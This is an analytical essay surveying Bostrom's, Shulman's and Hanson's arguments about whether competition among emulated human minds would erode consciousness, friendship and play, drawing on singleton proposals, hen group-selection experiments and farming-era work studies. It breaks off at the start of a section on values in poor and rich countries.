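The outsourcing scenario begins when researchers learn to isolate parts of an emulated brain and connect them to parts of other brains. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. An em might first rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans the em's goals and runs its life better than the em could. Some ems would rather do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects them to lose ground to more efficient rivals.

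In Alexander's machine economy, owners remove whatever does not help with the work. Here the ems do this to themselves through a series of individually sensible purchases, so a law against tampering with other people's minds would not prevent it. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares the process to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that evolved in a laboratory. It no longer had to infect anything, so it lost most of its length and outcompeted the original strands. Sotala expects technology to loosen the constraints on human minds in the same way, tempting people to discard whatever those constraints had made necessary.

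Bostrom acknowledges that a market in separate modules might never develop, because modules might have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or link to other brains at high speed.

The argument that outsourcing would lead to a loss of consciousness is weaker. Bostrom points out that most people think a company has no consciousness beyond that of its members, and that a surgeon who removes one module from a brain does not harm the module. If the economy consisted only of things much larger or much smaller than a mind, it might be rich and complex but have no one in it to benefit. He calls this an uninhabited society, and adds that replacing neurons with silicon would not matter in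 itself. But the comparison with companies is loose, because employees exchange a few words a second, while linked modules could exchange signals as fast as the regions of one brain do. A cluster of modules might therefore be conscious. Bostrom claims only that we can imagine a society in which no such cluster is.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's all-work scenario, the most successful minds spend all their time on drab, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy things such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake because these activities, or the dispositions behind them, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom asks what grounds we have for thinking they will stay useful. The scenario does not depend on any theory of consciousness.

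*Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, reports that he leaves open whether ems would be happy working all the time. In his 2004 paper, he says a world of conscious drudges would still be radically impoverished.

People in rich countries have more leisure than most of their ancestors, so the scenario may seem far-fetched to them. Bostrom answers, much like Hanson with his idea of a "dreamtime", that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires do not fit our present circumstances, and couples often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology stood still long enough, evolution would probably close the gap by favouring a direct wish for offspring or a dislike of birth control. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman.

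Copying ems could bring average income down to subsistence almost at once, because a copy needs no childhood. Bostrom thinks an em population could double in days or less, and that a guaranteed income for every em would soon bankrupt any state that allowed unlimited copying. If the population doubled every week, the economy doubled every month, and average income started at a thousand times subsistence, income would fall to subsistence in about 13 weeks.

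### Whether art and play could survive as display

The disequilibrium does not explain every apparently useless activity. Bostrom notes that people danced and joked in the Pleistocene too, when their desires fitted their surroundings better. One explanation is costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is reliable evidence of health, and peahens have evolved to like it. Wit and musical talent are likewise evidence of a good brain. If ems also needed to advertise qualities that others cannot easily see, competition might preserve wit and music.

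Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which ems do not need because they reproduce by copying. Second, better ways of proving one's qualities may replace display. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, future displays may not be worth having. They might resemble the nightingale's song, but they might also resemble a toad's croak, or the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, where rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

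The point about auditing is strongest for ems, because an employer who can give a hundred copies a week's trial does not need to judge their intelligence by their sense of humour. The point about mating is less persuasive, since people also joke and sing to win friends and allies, and ems would still have colleagues to impress.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggests that our taste for art and play may already be a leftover that selection now works against but has not had time to remove. If so, productive people's enjoyment of music today is little evidence that music helps them. This weakens Hanson's reply to Alexander that human traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, since they helped under conditions that have largely disappeared.

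### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which rivals could outcompete eudaemonic agents, the minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies. The rivals might gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until no such agents are left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

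Bostrom regards both scenarios as disasters. He doubts that a dwindling minority could protect its property forever against much stronger neighbours. Even if it could, those neighbours, which he compares to a spreading fire, would have used up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

A falling share of the economy is not bad in itself, however. Bostrom later says the goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and that property-owning robots without feelings could help if they enlarged the whole economy. If eudaemonic agents own all of an economy of 100 units, and later own 5 per cent of an economy of 10,000, they have 500 units and are better off. The other 9,500 units are a loss only to the extent that eudaemonic agents could have obtained and used them themselves. Extinction is therefore a much clearer disaster than a falling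 share. A stable minority with secure property would preserve friendship and play, though most of the economy around it would not be humane.

### Why perfect copying does not help

One safeguard is to stop harmful kinds of mind from arising. Bostrom thinks that advanced societies could prevent random copying errors almost completely by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new kinds of mind could still arise if ems combined modules with unforeseen results, added new abilities, picked up new ideas or changed as they grew older. Preventing all of this might require society to ban experiment and never reorganise itself, which Bostrom also considers undesirable.

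His more important objection is that the harmful variants already exist. At least some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure or outsource their thinking to get ahead. If doing so gives them an advantage, their copies will multiply until they dominate. Perfect copying makes this worse because it preserves their ambitions as faithfully as it preserves anyone else's love of music.

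A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion shows how small the difference in copying rates can be. In the example, 99 per cent of people make one copy a year, and the other 1 per cent do the same but add an extra copy every ten years. The majority doubles each year and the minority multiplies by about 2.1, so the minority grows by 5 per cent a year relative to the majority. The two groups are equal after about 94 years. If the minority had started as a single person among 8 billion, it would have taken about 467 years to equal the majority, only five times as long even though the trait was 80 million times rarer at the start. Screening therefore has to catch practically everyone with the trait.

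Careful screening is conceivable with only a thousand or so founders. But every project that scans people would have to use the same screen, and employers would have a strong reason to look for the people it keeps out. Someone would have to enforce the screen against employers, which would itself restrict competition.

Existing variation among people would not produce Bostrom's outcomes by itself. Nobody alive today works without pause or lacks an inner life, and selection among unaltered humans could go no further than the most driven existing people, most of whom have friends and a sense of humour. Competition could go further only if there were new kinds of mind. Even if nobody without humour ever appeared by chance, such minds could come from people who agreed to have their humour removed, or to buy a module that made it unnecessary, and some people probably would agree.

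If friendship and play put ems at a lasting disadvantage, starting with copies of humans is not enough to keep their economy humane. Some humans would give up their friends for a larger market share, though others would refuse. Bostrom assumes that friendship and play are a disadvantage to explore what would follow. Hanson disputes this assumption, at least for the early em era.

### Changing what competition rewards

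Since harmful variants will exist, Bostrom focuses on the conditions that decide which minds multiply. Laws and institutions already affect who prospers, so he sees nothing unnatural in arranging them to favour eudaemonic agents. He does not want to eliminate all other agents, because many minds without feelings would be harmless or useful, as other species are to us. Only those that reduce the room available to eudaemonic agents are a danger.

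A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be expensive, because the scenario assumes that outsourcing is often the most efficient way to work. Bostrom prefers to tax it and to subsidise eudaemonic kinds of mind. Suppose an em's accounts and its conversations with customers would each cost 100 if the em did them itself, while a module could do the accounts for 10 and the conversations for 95. A 20 per cent tax on outsourced work would raise the module's prices to 12 and 114, so the em would outsource only the accounts. Under a ban, it would have to do both jobs itself.

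Deciding which minds qualify for a subsidy would be hard, because officials would need a test of which minds are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake. Competition would then favour the cheapest mind that could pass the test, and that mind might only imitate enjoyment.

A believer in free markets might ask why any of this is necessary, since people who value eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on them, as the music-loving em with capital does. Bostrom has three replies.

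- **Property may not be secure.** Powerful rivals could take it by force or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect protection of existing property would leave unclaimed resources, above all in space, to whoever got there first.
- **The owners' values may change.** If some eudaemonic agents or their descendants lose interest in such a life, at least as many others have to move in the opposite direction to keep the numbers up. Bostrom suggests that an em about to modify itself could appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change.
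- **The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good.** Everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they pay. If a million people would each gain 10 from it, and each contribution costs 1 and provides a millionth of what is needed, a contributor gets back only 0.00001 from their own payment. Nobody pays, although all of them would be better off if everyone did.

The argument about property is most serious for ems who already live on capital. *Superintelligence 18* suggests that biological humans with some investments would do quite well if they kept most of their property and did not multiply too fast. Another participant proposes treating each lineage as a single citizen with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and responsibility for supporting its own copies, so that a lineage that multiplied recklessly would impoverish only itself.

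Critics in the same discussion reply that less efficient lineages would still have to defend their holdings against military, political and computer attacks, so the scheme needs an enforcer strong enough to restrain everyone. Most minds would also live in the crowded lineages, because those lineages make more of them. The scheme could save eudaemonic agents from extinction while their share of the population still shrank.

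### Whether only a singleton could make it last

Bostrom concludes that the enforcer must be a *singleton*, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. If a single country taxed outsourcing, its rivals would outgrow it until it lost its influence or gave up the tax. Shulman describes the same problem for any state that forbids a profitable practice. The country might give up the tax early if its leaders foresaw this. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can adopt policies that lower output without being outgrown.

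Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of powers, or even a shared moral code that includes its own means of enforcement. Shulman describes another route to a singleton, through lineages whose copies will sacrifice themselves for a common aim. Bostrom also admits that eudaemonic agents might survive a general war without any plan. The sides would probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic agents and their rivals, and some eudaemonic agents could bargain their way into the winning coalition. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the other winners could not later betray these agents. But that coalition would also amount to a singleton, and the world would have reached it through great losses.

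Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, tests the claim that nothing else would do. Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers, but their land fed more people, and in the long run they won the fights over territory. Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If it is unavoidable without at least one of them, then

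P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail has to accept a risk of at least 12.5 per cent. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 80 per cent sure of each.

People sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements about copying minds would be harder to police, because a server is easier to hide than a boat in someone else's place. Assadi hopes that technology will make promises easier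 to verify but warns that it may also help cheats. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote deceptive nuclear inspection software that was meant to look honest to expert judges. The winning program could wrongly confirm that an object containing very little fissile material was a weapon.

This is only a partial counterexample to Bostrom, because his definition of a singleton already includes stable alliances and enforceable moral codes. Any coordination strong enough to hold back competition everywhere therefore counts as a singleton, which makes part of his claim true by definition. The rest of his claim is that no local refuge can last, which would be false if defence were much easier than attack. Remote islands such as the Andamans protected foragers from farmers for thousands of years, until ships improved. An em city that nobody could invade, starve or hack could keep its holidays however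 fast its neighbours grew. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence that much.

Bostrom also says little about how long a local power could hold out. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, which arguably makes them less competitive, yet they have not disappeared. Technology may change too fast for selection to weed out such practices, in which case that protection would end if technical progress stopped. A power whose humane policies reduced its output only slightly could also last much longer than one that gave up half its output, though how much such policies would reduce output is a separate dispute. Bostrom has therefore not shown that a singleton is the only remedy, though it is the most direct one he considers.

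### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom admits that creating a singleton could increase other risks, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes "global and permanent". A singleton has no rivals, prevents internal challenges to its constitution, and decides which kinds of mind may multiply. These features let it protect eudaemonic agents, but they would also protect a tyrant. Bostrom does not recommend building a singleton and treats what to do now as a separate question.

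In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be much more stable than any earlier one. Its leaders would see no better way of life abroad, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson adds that a world government might decay. Software, legal codes, firms and empires tend to become more rigid with age, and competitors usually replace them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so its failure would affect everyone. But in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he doubts that a world government of any existing type would last long, and worries more about a competent one with bad values.

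Decay would also undermine Bostrom's remedy, since a singleton has to last as long as the pressure it holds back. Assadi notes that even a million years of world government would be only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a singleton might arise from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work. If the first project to build it improved its systems fast enough, its lead over everyone else could make it a world government in practice. The note tentatively argues that this possibility strengthens the case for several democratic governments running the project together, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also favours an explicitly temporary constitution, because people would be better able to design a lasting one later.

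Forethought's note proposes giving each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes, because with one vote per person, whichever country multiplied its digital citizens fastest could take power. Copying creates this problem for any democratic singleton. In Bostrom's scenario, the minds that copy themselves most freely could repeal the taxes that restrain them by outvoting the eudaemonic agents. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change.

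A singleton meant to end the competition would protect friendship and play only if its rulers cared about them. Ordinary human motives could lead them to care. But human variety is a problem here too, because some people would want permanent power for its own sake, and they would compete hardest to control the singleton.

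## Shulman's superorganisms: copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

The kind of singleton Bostrom describes needs builders who stay united long enough to create it. Shulman argues that an em economy would produce such builders without anyone planning it. He calls them *superorganisms*, groups of related ems who will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects competition to favour lineages whose members accept deletion, because they can get more work out of the same hardware than lineages whose members want to go on living. He presents the argument as a brief sketch, without a formal model.

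### What a lineage gains from deletion

Shulman's method starts from the same idea as Hanson's spurs and Alexander's rested surgeon. An employer saves an em when it is working at its best, starts a copy from that state for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, the em studies the task first, the employer saves it again, and copies of the new state each do part of the work. Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour.

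Shulman pays more attention than Hanson to what a copy wants when its job is over. A self-concerned copy would rather escape than be deleted, so someone has to guard it or bargain with it, whereas a member of a superorganism lets another member take its place.

Working from peak states raises output only once. Shulman expects larger long-run gains from experiments. A lineage could try training methods on many copies and build on the best performers. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experimenters must be free to delete their failures. Some successful alterations would work only on the mind they were tested on. The more often that happens, the greater the advantage of a lineage that experiments on itself over those that refuse.

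Deletion also makes trust easier to establish. All copies of a saved state start with the same loyalties, so a lineage can test some of them exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of the software, and rely on the results for the others. This trust helps the lineage profit from its improvements. If an improved em copied itself as fast as it could, its wage would soon fall to subsistence and the lineage would earn little from its costly experiments. A firm selling the improved em would need courts to stop pirates, who would have far more to gain than software pirates do today. Members of a superorganism could instead agree to limit their copying.

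### From higher output to a majority

When wages are at subsistence, these gains threaten everyone else. In a simple illustration, hardware rents for 10 an hour, and a fresh copy at its peak does 10 units of work an hour. A self-concerned em, which sleeps and gets bored, averages 4. Competition among the peak copies pushes the price of a unit down to 1. The self-concerned em then earns 4 an hour but owes 10 in rent, so it cannot live on its wages. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become most of the em population in an unregulated market.

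A state that banned the practice would risk being outgrown, as with any other profitable practice, and Shulman adds a military danger. If two powers could each destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants, self-concerned people who attacked would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, the same loss would be no worse than its routine daily deletions, because it could restore the lost members from saved states as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. If its hardware doubled every month, it would return to full numbers in about 100 days.

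Fear of death would therefore not deter such a power. Its neighbours would have to threaten something it values, such as its archive of saved states or the cause its members serve. But the example shows only that a superorganism could bear the losses of an attack. Whether it would choose to attack depends on its aims, and one devoted to protecting other people would count the victims on the other side as a reason not to attack.

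### Human motives for accepting deletion

Shulman points out that several motives and beliefs already found in people would be enough to start a superorganism.

Patriotism is one motive that could lead a copy to sacrifice itself. A soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Another motive is consequentialism, the view that only an act's outcomes make it right or wrong. A consequentialist might agree to be replaced by an em that would do more good.

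A third comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to their later self. Someone who agrees might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening's drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question concerned a person's successor, while ems in a superorganism would also have to accept ending for the sake of siblings copied from the same original.

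Even a selfish em has a reason to make its copies less selfish. Suppose Anna cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C, whom she cares about equally. If each copy then cares only about itself, B may ruin C for a small gain, which Anna would consider a loss. So before the split, she does best to make B and C care about each other as much as about themselves.

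Selection would then strengthen these motives. In a human soldier, patriotism competes with fear, love of family and the wish to go home. If a lineage repeatedly tests its members for loyalty and copies those who pass, patriotism will persist and the competing motives will weaken. Whereas competition in Bostrom's scenarios strips away things that people value, here it magnifies a trait that people often admire, until the population is unlike any human society even though all its motives came from humans. An em economy could therefore keep its human-derived dispositions and still become inhumane, if competition greatly changed their relative strength.

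### What a saved state protects

The same technique can protect humane values. If 1 per cent of the judges in a city who still cared about the poor stopped caring each year, half would have stopped after 69 years. If the city restarted every judge each morning from the same file, they would care as much after a thousand years as on the first day. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one of them for every other resident. They could keep weapons of mass destruction out of circulation, limit copying and defend a liberal democratic constitution. They could also run a totalitarian state that never ended, because restarting from a saved file preserves a fanatic's values too.

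Restarting has drawbacks even when the original is kind. A judge who is restarted each morning cannot slowly come to see that a law she enforces is unjust. If the lineage updates its file so that she can use what she has learned, each update is another chance for her values to drift, and tests will catch only the changes testers think to look for. Restarting also doesn't stop selection, since whoever controls the archive can start copying a different file.

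A lineage can also preserve a value without giving anyone the chance to live by it. A copy may love its friends and card games as much as the original did, but if it works for an hour and then ends, it never sees those friends or plays cards. The economy would be humane only if the superorganism's work allowed somebody to enjoy such things, perhaps its retired members, other lineages or biological humans.

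Saved states might also help rival powers trust one another. Shulman describes a treaty between two powers, each governed by copies from its own lineage. Joint teams from both lineages inspect everyone for violations. They run inside a program whose code is open to all, which protects them from tampering, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, which leaves no room for hidden signals. The powers regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so neither side has to fear that they will carry its secrets home. By extending such agreements, many superorganisms could together form a singleton.

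They would have good reason to try, because under unrestrained competition an alteration that raised output but carried some risk of insanity or changed values could become impossible to refuse. In space, competing colonists might end up using almost all their resources to colonise faster. Shulman thinks that superorganisms lower the risk of this kind of waste but raise the risk of a singleton with bad values. He also thinks selection may make ems quite inhuman before they manage to coordinate. He therefore suggests choosing, testing and educating the first ems for benevolence, so that the superorganisms that grow out of them start with good values. On this view, human decency helps but is not enough unless it shapes the institutions that control copying before competition erodes it.

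### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are needed to get them. Successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Hanson infers that shared values are hard to maintain, and harder in larger groups.

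He suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. He doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

Restarting every worker from a single version avoids that problem but creates another. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and that knowledge may be hard to merge into one mind. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism could keep a separate version for each job, but would then have to keep the values of all those versions in line, which is the problem Hanson started with.

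He also thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before copying itself, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Farmers have long lived with something similar, facing starvation if their land did not feed them. Competition would favour ems who accepted such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this acceptance requires much less selection than devotion to a group would. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among their own members would add little cost.

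Copies end in both accounts, but the difference between them affects how humane the economy would be. An em that ends because it signed a contract can still have savings, private friendships and aims of its own, while one that has given itself up to its lineage may have none of these.

Contracts could plausibly substitute for devotion, but when wages are at subsistence, Hanson's argument also requires them to cost less. A copy whose time is up has a strong incentive to break its promise, so someone has to pay for enforcement. If, for example, enforcement cost 2 per cent of output and devotion cost 5 per cent in lost flexibility, contracts would win, but if the figures were reversed, the devoted lineage would gradually take over. Hanson gives reasons to expect that devotion costs more than it saves, though neither he nor Shulman offers a measurement.

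His argument about scale is stronger. In an addition to the post, he grants that many workers in the same line of business would be copies of one intensely trained em, and that they could coordinate a bit more easily. But he sees no reason why this should extend to a whole civilisation. A reader of the post adds that shared values help only if they are the right ones. Members of a superorganism must put the group above themselves. Copies who each value their own life most will still fight over scarce servers, even though they have the same values.

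### Choosing hens or choosing cages

Shulman and Hanson disagree partly about whether competition among ems would act mainly on individuals or on groups. Poultry breeders have had to face a version of that question, because a hen in a shared cage affects how many eggs her neighbours lay. Geneticists write her total effect on the cage as

*T* = *D* + (*n* − 1)*S*

where *D* is the effect of her genes on her own output, *S* is their effect on each cage mate's output, and *n* is the number of hens in the cage. Take a bully in a cage of nine who lays 20 more eggs a year than average but costs each of the other eight hens 5 eggs. Her total effect is 20 − 40, or a loss of 20 eggs. A farmer who breeds from the best layers will breed from her, while one who breeds from the best cages will not.

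The geneticist William Muir tested this with White Leghorn hens in an experiment that began in 1982 (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed each father's offspring together in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. For comparison, he housed an unselected line in single-bird cages. The figures below are for the selected families.

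| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, whose mortality was 9.1 per cent. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. Better survival also explains most of the extra eggs, since survival time roughly doubled while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third.

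A more dramatic version of the story circulates widely. The introduction to Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, describes a parallel experiment that bred from the most productive hen in each cage and produced vicious birds, with only three of nine hens left alive in one cage. The evidence for this experiment is less direct. The abstract of Muir's 1996 paper mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected one. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared those two lines with a commercial strain, and *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, a set of lecture slides, labels the commercial birds "individually selected". Muir says in the interview that he used a poultry company's birds to demonstrate the results, and that egg breeders had started testing hens in single cages. A hen caged alone has no other birds to attack,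 so such a test would overlook aggression rather than reward it.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), however, state in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. Muir also saw harm in earlier work, when he selected for flour beetles that could survive in a group on very little food and they evolved to grow fast and eat the slower-growing ones. That is a worrying precedent for ems competing over scarce hardware.

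The quail experiment is a cleaner test of the effect of housing relatives together. Muir and his co-authors used the same statistical method to select two lines for body weight, but kept one in cages of 16 relatives and the other in cages of unrelated birds. Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding among the relatives and by only 0.13 grams among the unrelated birds. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the first line and 8.5 per cent in the second.

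The lecture slides explain why relatives do better. When a breeder picks the best individuals, the total output of the group rises or falls according to the sign of

*r* Var(*T*) + (1 − *r*)[Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1)Cov(*D*, *S*)]

Here *r* is the average relatedness of cage mates, Var measures how much a quantity varies among birds, and Cov(*D*, *S*) is negative if good layers tend to be bullies. Among unrelated birds, *r* is zero and only the bracket remains. If bullying is strong enough, the bracket is negative, and choosing the best birds makes the flock worse. In the slides' example, with groups of eight and a correlation of −0.6 between *D* and *S*, choosing the best birds improves the flock once relatedness passes about 0.11. Half-siblings, at 0.25, are well above that. For clones, *r* is 1 and the bracket disappears, so choosing the best individual is the same as choosing the best group,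 as Muir also says in the interview.

Copies of one em are effectively clones. If they work together, a version that bullies its colleagues is bullying copies of itself, which lowers its own score. Ordinary selection for output should therefore produce some cooperation within lineages, which supports Shulman.

It also weakens Hanson's argument that, because evolution has long fitted human minds for loyal teams, making them more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. But human teams are not made up of clones. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the loss to the helper. A gene for helping siblings, with *r* at one half, spreads only if the benefit is more than twice the loss, while a gene for helping clones, with *r* at one, spreads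 whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. The limits of human loyalty may reflect how distantly related our ancestors' companions were, and they are weak evidence of how much agility a more loyal mind would lose.

Animals bred to live peacefully in their own group can still be attacked by outsiders. According to Muir, the American pig breeder Newsham Hybrids used group selection with great success, but new owners discarded the lines because other pigs beat up the group-selected pigs when the herds were mixed. Breeding from whole families also leaves less variety for later improvement. Hanson similarly fears that copying a single version of a mind would slow innovation.

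Much of this does not carry over to people. Muir decided which birds lived together, let no bird change groups and removed whole families that did badly. People move between firms and countries, and failed groups rarely vanish along with all their members. People also change their behaviour without anyone breeding them. After a lecture on the hens, a woman told the biologist David Sloan Wilson that her university department, which rewarded only individual achievement, was like the aggressive cage. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* recommends judging scientists by the groups they belong to. Such reforms work mainly by changing people's incentives, and a department can reverse them.

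Ems fit the hen breeder's conditions better than people do, because employers could copy whole teams, forbid transfers and delete teams that did badly. But the hens' welfare improved because dead hens lay no eggs, so a farmer who chose the most productive cages also chose cages where hens survived. Deleting an em does almost no harm to its lineage and frees hardware for a fresh copy. Selection among groups of ems could therefore favour peace between copies without favouring long lives for any of them.

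## What happened to human values in poor farming societies

The history of farming is the closest real case of ordinary human minds living under scarcity for a very long time, though nobody has bred people as Muir bred his hens. From about 10,000 years ago until the last few centuries, more and more people lived by growing crops or herding animals. Population growth kept most of them poor, and a bad harvest could kill them, but nobody could edit or copy their brains. If scarcity alone were enough to remove friendship, play and charity from human life, hundreds of generations of farmers should have lost them.

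### Foragers, farmers and the rich

Hanson's 2010 blog post *Two Types of People* contrasts foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, with farmers. In his account, foragers share, travel, make music and expect a say in group decisions. They dislike bragging and domination, and they are reluctant to discipline their children. Farmers, he says, work longer hours at duller jobs, control themselves, stay faithful to their spouses and believe in powerful gods who enforce social rules. They accept a hierarchy with hereditary elites at the top and slaves at the bottom, and violence towards foreigners, children, slaves and animals bothers them less. Hanson thinks people live like farmers when they are poor and go back to forager ways when they can afford to.

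He compiled the list from a year's reading and gives no data for it. In *Forage vs Farm Future* he explains how the change could have happened. Ten thousand years was too short for people to adapt fully to farming through genetic change, so religion, honour and politeness had to make them act against their forager instincts. He expects fear to enforce such norms better among the poor. He suggests that the same devices could work on ems, and that religious ems might accept deletion more readily. One reader replied that religious people are less accepting of death than the stereotype suggests.

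Hanson has since tested his theory informally in *Staying Like Foragers*. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89 per cent in the last century were towards forager ways, against 59 and 65 per cent in the two centuries before and 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726. That fits his theory, but it is weaker evidence than measurements of living people, because the same models listed and classified the changes, and their training data may well include his theory.

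### How hard farmers worked

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins claimed in 1966, with little data, that foragers had abundant leisure until markets led people to want more goods. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) used records from eight small societies, including Kenyan herders and Amazonian gardeners. Between 1972 and 1987, anthropologists visited randomly chosen people at random times of day and noted what they were doing, which produced 45,019 observations of 863 adults.

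Men who worked only for their own households worked about 45 hours a week, counting housework and childcare. Men who did only commercial work worked 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked about 53 hours whether or not they worked for the market. When Bhui and colleagues added time diaries from 14 mostly rich countries, the gap for men was still 10 or 11 hours, though it fell to between 6 and 8 under other definitions of work. Few people in the small societies did mostly commercial work, so the estimate of their hours is rough. The data also cannot show what caused the longer hours.

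This study compares market work with household work, not farming with foraging. Only one of the eight societies, the Efe of central Africa, came close to living by foraging, and its members worked the second-fewest hours. But the comparison with market work may be more useful for thinking about ems, who could not grow what they need and would have to sell their labour to pay for hardware.

*Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, a study of the Agta of the northern Philippines, isolates the effect of farming better because it compares camps of the same people in the same place. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues observed 142 adults in ten camps four times a day. The share of out-of-camp work that was not foraging, mostly farm labour, ranged from nothing in some camps to 80 per cent in others. Over that range, leisure fell by about 15 percentage points of daylight,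 or nearly two hours in a 12-hour day. Women's leisure fell by about 22 points, while the change for men was too small to distinguish from chance. Ten camps is a small sample, and Dyble and colleagues warn against extrapolating to prehistory, partly because the Agta trade much of their meat and fish for rice.

The two studies differ on whose hours rise, with women's rising among the Agta and men's in the eight societies. Evidence on physical effort is mixed too. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, measured the energy that 30 Hadza foragers in Tanzania used over 11 days. For their body size, the Hadza used no more than Europeans and Americans, while farmers in Nigeria, Gambia and Bolivia used more than either. But *Physical Activity and Modernization among Bolivian Amerindians* reports that the Tsimane, who garden as well as hunt, are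 mostly about as active as foragers and farmers elsewhere.

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that the first cereal growers got no more food for an hour's work than foragers did, so a higher hourly yield was probably not why people took up farming. This agrees with Assadi's account, in which farming spread because it fed more people per acre and farming societies' armies won.

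Hanson is therefore probably right that farmers worked more than foragers, but the increase was moderate. Farmers worked a quarter or a third more by the larger estimates above, whereas Bostrom's minds do nothing but work.

### Values in poor and rich countries

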